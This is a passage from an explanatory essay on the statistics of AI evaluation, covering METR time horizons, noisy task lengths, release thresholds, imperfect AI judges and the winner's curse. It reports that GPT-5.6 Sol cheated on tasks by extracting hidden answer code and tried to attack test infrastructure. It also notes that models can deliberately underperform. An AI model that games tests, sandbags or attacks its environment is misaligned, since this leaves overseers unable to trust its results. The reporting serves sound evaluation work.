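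A made-up suite shows how this changes the horizon. Suppose it has 60 tasks that really take 4 hours, 30 that take 8 and 12 that take 16. A model succeeds on 60%, 50% and 40% of them respectively, so its true 50% horizon is 8 hours. The recorded length of each task is equally likely to be half the true length, exactly right or double. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are then:

| Recorded length | Really 4 hours | Really 8 hours | Really 16 hours | Model's success rate |
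|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 20 | 10 | 4 | 55% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 10 | 4 | 47% |
| 32 hours | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40% |

The success rate now crosses 50% at a recorded length of about 12 hours, 1.5 times the true horizon. Neither ten times as many tasks nor more attempts by the model would change the percentages. Although the errors in the individual lengths are random, they bias the horizon. METR's published ranges don't include this bias, because the resampling treats every recorded length as correct.

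The direction of the bias depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. METR finds that errors in task lengths increase the measured 50% horizons of the strongest models but have little effect on those of models before Opus 4.5. The same errors reduce the measured 80% horizons of nearly all models. When the recorded time for a long task is too short, a model's failure on it looks like a failure on an easy task, and the 80% horizon is especially sensitive to such failures.

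METR first checked the size of the effect by treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. A few tasks with wildly exaggerated lengths therefore can't explain the long horizons. But the cap doesn't correct errors below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task recorded as taking 6.

### Estimating the bias by adding more noise

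Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded lengths, but METR can add more errors and see how the horizon responds. *Simulation-extrapolation*, or SIMEX, uses that response to estimate what the horizon would be with no errors at all. METR applied it in four steps:

1. It estimated the existing noise. On a logarithmic scale, one person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78 and a researcher's estimate has one of 1.05. If n people complete the task, the variance of their average is 0.78²/n.
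2. It multiplied the recorded lengths by random factors, adding λ times the existing variance. For each value of λ, it made 200 altered data sets and recalculated the horizon for each.
3. It fitted a curve to the results, of the form (horizon with extra noise) / (observed horizon) = e^(bλ), and estimated b.
4. It extended the curve to λ = −1, where the added variance would exactly cancel the existing variance. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon times e^(−b).

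The correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that adding the same amount of noise again lengthened the horizon by about 57% on the fitted curve.

Overall, METR estimates that correcting for noisy task lengths could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 12-hour horizon would fall to 8.4 hours on the central estimate, with a possible range of 4.8 to 12. The range is wide partly because the effect of noise depends on chance. When METR added about as much noise to Opus 4.6's data as they already contain, 95% of the results lay between no change and an increase of 150%. The original errors are a single random draw, so METR can't tell whether they lengthened the horizon a lot or hardly at all.

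The extrapolation adds uncertainty. Every simulation has more noise than the real data, so the result depends on the curve keeping the same shape at lower noise levels, where METR cannot test it. METR also has to know the size of the noise beforehand. It estimated this from tasks that people had completed, which include few of the longest ones.

The horizon from the same-slope version falls by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, because noise had lengthened it less. After correction, the four curves for which METR could calculate a 50% horizon all put Opus 4.6's horizon between about 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all four rely on the same assumptions about the noise, so their agreement doesn't test those assumptions.

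### When the result depends on how METR scores cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

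| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a far larger gap than any of the modelling choices produced for Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

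By then the suite was too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly.

On 20 November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need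 judgement. Longer tasks should help to show where a strong model starts to fail, but they will reduce the bias from noisy task lengths only if METR also knows how long the tasks take people.

### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters usually describe the growth of time horizons with a doubling time. In its January release, METR gave doubling times of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

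Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings is log₂(167/12), or 3.8. If the true starting point is half or twice the measured one, the forecast needs one doubling more or fewer:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Days, doubling every 89 days | Days, doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
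| 6 hours | 4.8 | 427 | 943 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 338 | 747 |
| 24 hours | 2.8 | 249 | 550 |

A factor-of-2 error in the starting point moves the date by one doubling time, which is either 89 or 196.5 days. Choosing between the two doubling times moves it by 409 days. The 30% correction for noisy task lengths moves the date by about half a doubling time, which looks minor by comparison.

But a bias that affects only the newest models also changes the measured growth rate. Suppose the best horizon rises from 45 minutes to 12 hours in 600 days. That is four doublings of 150 days each, and at that rate the horizon would reach 167 hours in another 570 days. Now suppose the first value is right but the second should have been 8.4 hours. The horizon then doubled about 3.5 times, once every 172 days, and the remaining 4.3 doublings would take about 743 days. The correction delays the forecast date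 by 173 days, but the delay would be only 77 days if the doubling time had stayed at 150 days.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from version 1.0 of its suite to version 1.1, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new suite lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but it considers the new suite better overall. The new doubling time lies within the old one's range of 129 to 211 days.

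Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor may not always make it harder for an AI model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, horizons may have grown quickly in the 2-to-30-minute range because progress there was easy, and a forecast that extends that growth rate to longer tasks would give dates that are too early.

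### How revised estimates changed a published forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses METR's time horizons to forecast when AI will automate programming. It calls this milestone the "Automated Coder" and defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

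Revised measurements were one reason. The forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited the faster trend in version 1.1, the new models' results and further analysis of the existing data. At those rates, ten doublings would take 40 or 45 months instead of 55.

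Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1 year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new target is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings closer. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, that alone would bring the date forward by about 6 months. There were also smaller changes to the estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding and to Kokotajlo's assumptions about how fast progress would be afterwards. The project doesn't break down the shift by cause, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to METR's revisions.

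Opus 4.6 added a data point to this forecast, supported the shorter doubling time, and led Kokotajlo to lower the target. If its measured horizon was too long, the data point and the support for the shorter doubling time share the same error and don't count as independent evidence. The lower target may be sounder, depending on how much of Kokotajlo's impression came from seeing the model work. The forecasters also cited evidence that doesn't depend on METR's curve, the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

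### Whether the published ranges are wide enough

METR replies to most of these concerns that reasonable alternatives to its method generally give results within the ranges it already publishes. For Opus 4.6, the private-task result of 7 hours 11 minutes and the noise-corrected result of 7 hours 38 minutes are both well within the published range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and its ranges do reflect that choice. The errors are also small compared with the growth METR has measured. One version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, about a two-hundredth of Opus 4.6's, so an error of a factor of 2 in either horizon would still leave a very large increase.

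This is good support for the claim that horizons have grown quickly, but weaker support for any particular forecast. The range of 5.3 to 66 hours is so wide that falling inside it is a weak test. Most of the alternatives also lower the recent 50% horizons, so a forecaster who starts from METR's central value is more likely to predict a date that is too early than one that is too late. Combining corrections lowers the horizons further. With only private tasks and a correction for noise, METR's standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the range.

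The ranges also apply only to tasks like those in the suite, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. By Naam's calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's 80% horizon are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

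Part of that gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 15 months at 89 days each. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR measured on its test, and the delay will keep growing.

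## Judging a model against a safety threshold

Someone deciding whether to release a model has to say yes or no, while a forecaster can give a range of dates. Developers often set a limit in advance, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers or a dangerous ability that the model must not have without extra safeguards.

### From a low score to a safe model

A developer who releases a model after a good result is usually reasoning that "the model scored below the limit, so it is below the limit". This looks like a plain reading of the score, but it needs four premises:

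1. In the test, the model failed less often than the limit allows.
2. The failure rate in the test matches the model's true failure rate on tasks of this kind.
3. The marking caught every failure and counted nothing else as one.
4. The model did in the test whatever it would do in use.

Evaluators observe only a model's score and have to infer the true rate from it. That inference is unreliable when the noise is large compared with the score's distance from the limit. The marking can also be biased, as in the earlier example of a judge that was less accurate on a new version of a product. A model can also score below its ability because it refuses the questions, lacks the right tools or deliberately underperforms. For this reason, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum, lists testing a version of the model with weaker safety training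 as good practice.

Noise can cause a *false clearance*, where a model passes although its true failure rate is above the limit, or a *false alarm*, where a model fails although its true failure rate is below the limit.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it gives harmful answers to at most 10% of a certain kind of request. The model's true rate is 12%. The developer tries 100 independent requests and passes the model if it gives 10 or fewer harmful answers. The chance of exactly k harmful answers is C(100, k) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. Summing this for k from 0 to 10 gives 0.33, so the model passes about one time in three. The standard error of the measured rate is 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the 2-point gap between the model's true rate and the limit.

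The same test would also reject a model with a true rate of 8% about 18% of the time.

### What a safety margin costs

A developer can reduce false clearances by setting the pass mark below the limit, and the gap between them is a *safety margin*. One common way to choose it is to require that a model exactly at the limit should pass no more than 5% of the time. With 100 trials and a 10% limit, the developer can then accept at most 4 failures. With 1,000 trials, it can accept 84. The chances of passing are:

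| Pass mark | True rate 12% | True rate 8% | True rate 5% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 100 (no margin) | 33% | 82% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 4 failures in 100 | 0.5% | 9% | 44% | 95% |
| 84 failures in 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With the margin, the small test almost never wrongly clears the 12% model, but it rejects more than half of the models whose true rate is only half the limit. A developer who wants few mistakes of either kind has to run more trials.

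This margin covers only noise. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests leaving room for improvements in prompts and tools, which often come quickly after a release and can reveal abilities that the test missed.

### When a test finds no failures

A model can have a failure rate above zero even if it passes every trial in a test. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

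OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI built the tests from the hardest tasks in an earlier cyber evaluation, during which its agents had broken into another organisation's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not try in any of them.

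The post doesn't give the number of tests. Even if there were only ten, Astra is almost certainly better than its predecessor on these tasks, because a model that attacked 56% of the time would get through ten tests without an attack only about 3 times in 10,000. But the number matters a lot for estimating Astra's true attack rate, which could still be nearly 6% after 50 tests without an attack, or 0.3% after 1,000. At 0.3%, an agent that met 10,000 such situations would attack in about 30 of them. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

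### Testing again until the model passes

Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the developer runs the test ten times and accepts any pass, the model's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The model with a true rate of 12%, which had a one-in-three chance of passing the test without a margin, would have an 87% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

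This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. An engineer makes a small fix that has no effect and reruns the test, or a team tests several saved versions of a model and releases one that passed. Someone may also look for technical faults only after a bad result, and so repeat only the bad results. The 40% figure assumes that the ten tests are independent. If they reuse the same questions, their results tend to agree, and the chance of a lucky pass grows more slowly with each extra test.

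The simplest remedy is to count every run. Ten tests of 100 requests then become one test of 1,000, which a model passes with at most 84 failures. The model with a 12% failure rate almost never passes that test. If the developer needs a separate verdict each time, it can set a maximum number of tries in advance and divide the permitted risk among them. With ten tries, an unsafe model could have at most a 0.5% chance of passing each test.

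### Ten attempts at a network attack

Trials are cheap when each is a single request, but some safety tests need long, expensive runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic later gave AISI access to a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

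With ten attempts, an exact range from the binomial formula is safer than one from a bell curve. The lower end of the 95% range is the true success rate that would produce a result this high or higher 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce a result this low or lower 2.5% of the time. The range is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so any true rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more successes would appear 37% of the time.

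Overlapping ranges don't show that the checkpoints are equal, though. The newer one also completed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the later version as much stronger than the early one. The ten attempts are too few to settle the matter alone, since reliably telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take about 40 per checkpoint. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt.

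How much this uncertainty matters depends on the limit. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, so 3 in 10 is as conclusive as 6 in 10. Failures are much less informative. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and an evaluator might then report that it can't do the task. A limit on how often the model succeeds is harder to test, because chance can push the measured rate above or below the true one. If a regulator restricted models that succeed at least half the time, a model with a true rate of 50% should be restricted, but it would get 3 or fewer successes in 10 attempts about 17% of the time.

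The exact ranges also describe only this network, because all ten attempts used it. AISI notes that its simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets could be harder. But Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

### A trial that found no significant difference

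Small numbers of successes also limited the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

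The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but this does not show that the AI models gave no help, or *uplift*.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. When planning it, the researchers expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% with AI. The chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, was 73%.

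Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The task with the most successes was growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but these aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence, because reaching a late step in a task requires passing the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

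The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. But both analyses are consistent with no effect and with a doubling. The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

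### Who has to prove what

Whether the biology trial is enough to clear the models depends on which claim needs proof. If a developer may treat a model as harmless until somebody demonstrates uplift, the trial is enough. But a developer who has to show that the models don't double a beginner's chances can't clear them with the same data, because the range includes 2.

A small, noisy test will usually fail to prove either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, so it helps whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. If critics have to prove danger, a developer who runs such a test is likely to find nothing significant and release the model. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to run a bigger test.

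OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra without waiting for proof that its hacking ability had reached a safety threshold. The company's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. After a few days of preliminary results, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

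On 1 September, more than three weeks after taking the precautions, OpenAI firmly concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Experts also found that Astra could discover new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

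Anthropic was more definite about a different capability, the automation of AI research. It states that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross" the threshold for this capability in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's equivalent set of rules. Its reasons are that Opus 5 is about as capable at this work as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and is not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers and engineers.

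METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's similar conclusion about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same answer, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed. The survey also measured opinions about the model, which may all have been wrong in the same direction.

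These cases don't show that OpenAI is generally stricter than Anthropic. Astra had produced strong positive results before OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and the two companies were judging different capabilities. Anthropic has also moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the version of the policy it adopted in February 2026 gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can account for uncertainty that a pass mark leaves out, but it relies more on judgement and is harder for outsiders to check.

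### Weighing false alarms against false clearances

A developer could avoid every false clearance by never releasing anything, so the burden of proof has to depend on how much loss each mistake causes. Suppose the developer believes a model has probability q of being above the limit. Releasing it has an expected loss of q × C, where C is the loss from a false clearance. Holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − q) × A, where A is the loss from a false alarm. Holding it back has the lower expected loss whenever q is greater than A / (A + C). If a false clearance causes 20 times as much loss as a false alarm, the developer should hold back any model with more than a 1-in-21 chance (about 4.8%) of being above the limit.

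This calculation also shows whether a pass is strong enough evidence to release the model. Suppose one in five models like this one has a true failure rate of 12% and the rest have 8%, a mix the developer might estimate from past launches. If the model passes the 100-trial test without a margin, the probability that its true failure rate is 12% falls from 20% to about 9%, which is still too high to release it. If it passes with 4 failures or fewer, the probability falls to about 1.5%, which is low enough.

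The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers may reasonably send too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running extra tests. This is persuasive for an early test that takes little effort, where a false alarm leads only to a closer look. A developer can release models that pass comfortably, stop those that fail badly and run the more demanding tests on the rest.

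A false alarm does far more harm if it leads directly to a delay or a restriction. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI judged that Astra was above the threshold, but a false alarm would have had the same effects. Keeping a useful tool from defenders can itself reduce safety, so a very large value of C needs its own justification.

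### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Tests with thousands of trials are usually affordable only if an AI model marks the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a statistical test for this situation in *Noisy but Valid*. It assumes that the tested model's true failure rate is at or above the limit, α, and certifies the model only if the data make that assumption implausible.

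The method needs two numbers about the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A model exactly at the limit will have this share of its answers flagged, on average:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Suppose the limit on the true failure rate is 10%, and a lenient judge flags 60% of real failures and 1% of good answers. If a model's true failure rate is 12%, the judge will flag only about 8% of its answers. A developer who compares that 8% with the 10% limit will usually clear the model. The correct comparison is with α′, the share of answers this judge would flag if the true failure rate were exactly 10%, which is 6.9%.

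In practice, nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate them by having people mark a small sample of answers that the judge also marks, and then lower the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty. To keep the risk of a false clearance at about 5%, the share of flagged answers must be below:

c = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

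N is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers in the human-marked sample. The first term inside the square root is the ordinary noise in the large test, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

Suppose a better judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good answers, as estimated from 500 human-marked answers that include 50 failures. The judge then marks another 10,000 answers. For a 10% limit, α′ is 13.5% and c is 11.7%, so the model passes only if its estimated failure rate is below 7.9%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the pass mark would be 9.3%. If it used only the 500 human marks, the pass mark would be 7.8%. The 10,000 extra marks barely help because uncertainty about the judge's error rates cancels almost all the gain from the larger test.

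Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which the judge helps. For a model with a true failure rate of 5%, their formula implies that using the judge in this example would make the test worse than using human marks alone. When 95% of answers are good, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of the good answers produces about as many false flags as correct ones. A judge that flagged 95% of failures and only 1% of good answers would improve the test.

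Feng and colleagues tried the method on small models that classify abusive comments and on a chatbot's answers to unsafe requests. It kept the rate of false clearances near the intended 5%, and when the judge was good, it certified more safe models than human marks alone did. Prediction-powered inference, an existing family of methods, usually certified even more. They accept this disadvantage because their method shows how good the judge is, which helps a developer choose a better one.

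They describe the 5% risk as guaranteed, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks as the samples grow, so the true risk can exceed 5% in small samples. The method also struggles with rare failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, a human-marked sample of 500 will often contain no failures, which leaves no way to estimate how many failures the judge misses. This is a significant gap because the most serious harms are often rare.

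### How small allowances add up

A developer can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with one it has already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. If the new model does no worse on the same safety tests, or is no more capable at dangerous tasks, the developer applies the earlier verdict to it.

A developer that requires a new model to be "no worse" than an earlier one has to allow some margin, because noise makes it impossible to show that two models are exactly equal. Suppose a company's first model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the company accepts any new version that is at most 2 percentage points worse than the one before it. The next five versions could refuse 93%, 91%, 89%, 87% and 85%. Each would pass its comparison, but the last would fail to refuse 15% of harmful requests, three times the original rate. This could happen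 even with perfect measurements, because the rule compares each version only with the one before it.

The idea comes from medicine, where a non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. If each approved treatment becomes the comparison for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a treatment that is much worse than the original. Medical statisticians call this biocreep.

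Ten points is the worst case. If the changes between versions are as likely to be improvements as losses, they partly cancel, and five changes with a standard deviation of 1 point each would typically add up to only about 2 points. The losses build up when something pushes every version the same way. This happens with dangerous capabilities, for example, because developers try to make each model more capable than the last.

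Some of Anthropic's recent assessments rely partly on comparisons of this kind. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a model about as capable as Mythos 5 should get the same verdict, but objects that the tests of autonomous work no longer distinguish between such models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he quotes Anthropic's description of a newer internal model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the jump was not as large as an earlier one between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A long series of steps like these could cross a limit without any single step looking large. None of these examples shows that this has happened, and Anthropic also judges some questions directly, such as whether a model could replace its researchers.

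Comparing every new version with the original model, as well as with the version just before it, would stop the allowances from adding up. In the refusal example, the second new version would fail because it is 4 points worse than the original. Developers can also report how much worse a new version might be when a test finds no difference. Kaplan does this in the study of changes in model behaviour, which gives an upper limit on the change that each "no change" result could have missed. Both remedies need a test that can still tell the models apart. If the old and new models both score close to 100%, the developer needs a harder test and has to run the original model on it too.

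## Why the highest score is usually too high

A developer or buyer often picks the candidate with the highest score. Even if every candidate's score is unbiased, the winner's will usually be too high because of the picking itself. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. People who take their estimates at face value and pick the best-looking option should expect to be disappointed on average.

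The more common name, the *winner's curse*, comes from auctions of oil leases. Each company estimates how much oil is in the ground. The company with the most optimistic estimate bids the most and tends to pay too much. The simplest case is a single choice among a fixed set of options. Reusing the test questions for later choices, or choosing repeatedly in a loop, can add further errors.

### How picking the maximum creates a bias

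Suppose two models both have a true score of 70%, and luck independently moves each measured score up or down by 2 points with equal probability. Each measured score is right on average, but the higher of the two is 72% unless both scores come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher score therefore averages 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 68 = 71%, one point above the true score.

The general proof needs no assumption about the size or shape of the noise. Here, the winner is the model with the highest measured score, and the best model is the one with the highest true score. They may be different models.

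1. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the best model's, because it won.
2. The winner's true score is no higher than the best model's, by definition.
3. Measured score minus true score is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the best model.
4. The test results have no influence on which model is truly best, so the best model's error averages zero.
5. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

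*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes this argument and adds that the winning score is too high on average unless the winner is certain to be the best model despite the noise.

The lowest measured failure rate is usually too low. If ten versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 12% and a developer tests each on 100 separate requests, the lowest measured rate will average about 7%, which is below the 10% limit in the earlier release example.

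Averaging over many such choices doesn't remove the error. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) considers someone who picks the better-looking option in each of several situations and then averages the winning estimates to predict the overall result. For example, a company might choose between two translation models for each of ten languages. If the models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the winning score for each language is about 2.8 points too high on average, and so is the mean of all ten winning scores.

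### How large the inflation gets

The inflation grows with the number of options. A score with bell-curve noise has an 84% chance of landing less than one standard error above the truth, but the chance that 13 independent scores all do so is only about one in ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for up to ten equally good options, and the same calculation gives the figure for 13:

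| Equally good options | Average inflation of the top score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 13 | 1.67 |

Suppose 13 models each have a true score of 79% on a test with 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the top score would be about 82% on average, which is 1.67 × 1.8 = 3 points too high.

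On a real leaderboard, the errors are correlated because all the models attempt the same tasks. As in a paired comparison, shared luck doesn't affect which model wins, so only the luck that differs between models inflates the top score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the earlier example of two models facing the same easy and hard questions, the correlation was 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which would reduce the 3 points of inflation to 1.8. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce them to about 1.

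True differences between the models also reduce the inflation, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2006 paper included a simulation of three options whose true values are evenly spaced, and a reader's query led them to an error in it. The figures in the correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published are much larger:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average inflation |
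|---|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 33% | 0.85 standard errors |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With a gap of one standard error, the top scorer is the best option nearly three-quarters of the time, but its score is too high by more than half a standard error. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case.

### Regression to the mean and cheating

Regression to the mean applies to any extreme score, high or low, whether or not anyone acts on it. The winner's curse is the resulting overestimate when someone picks the option with the highest score and takes that score at face value.

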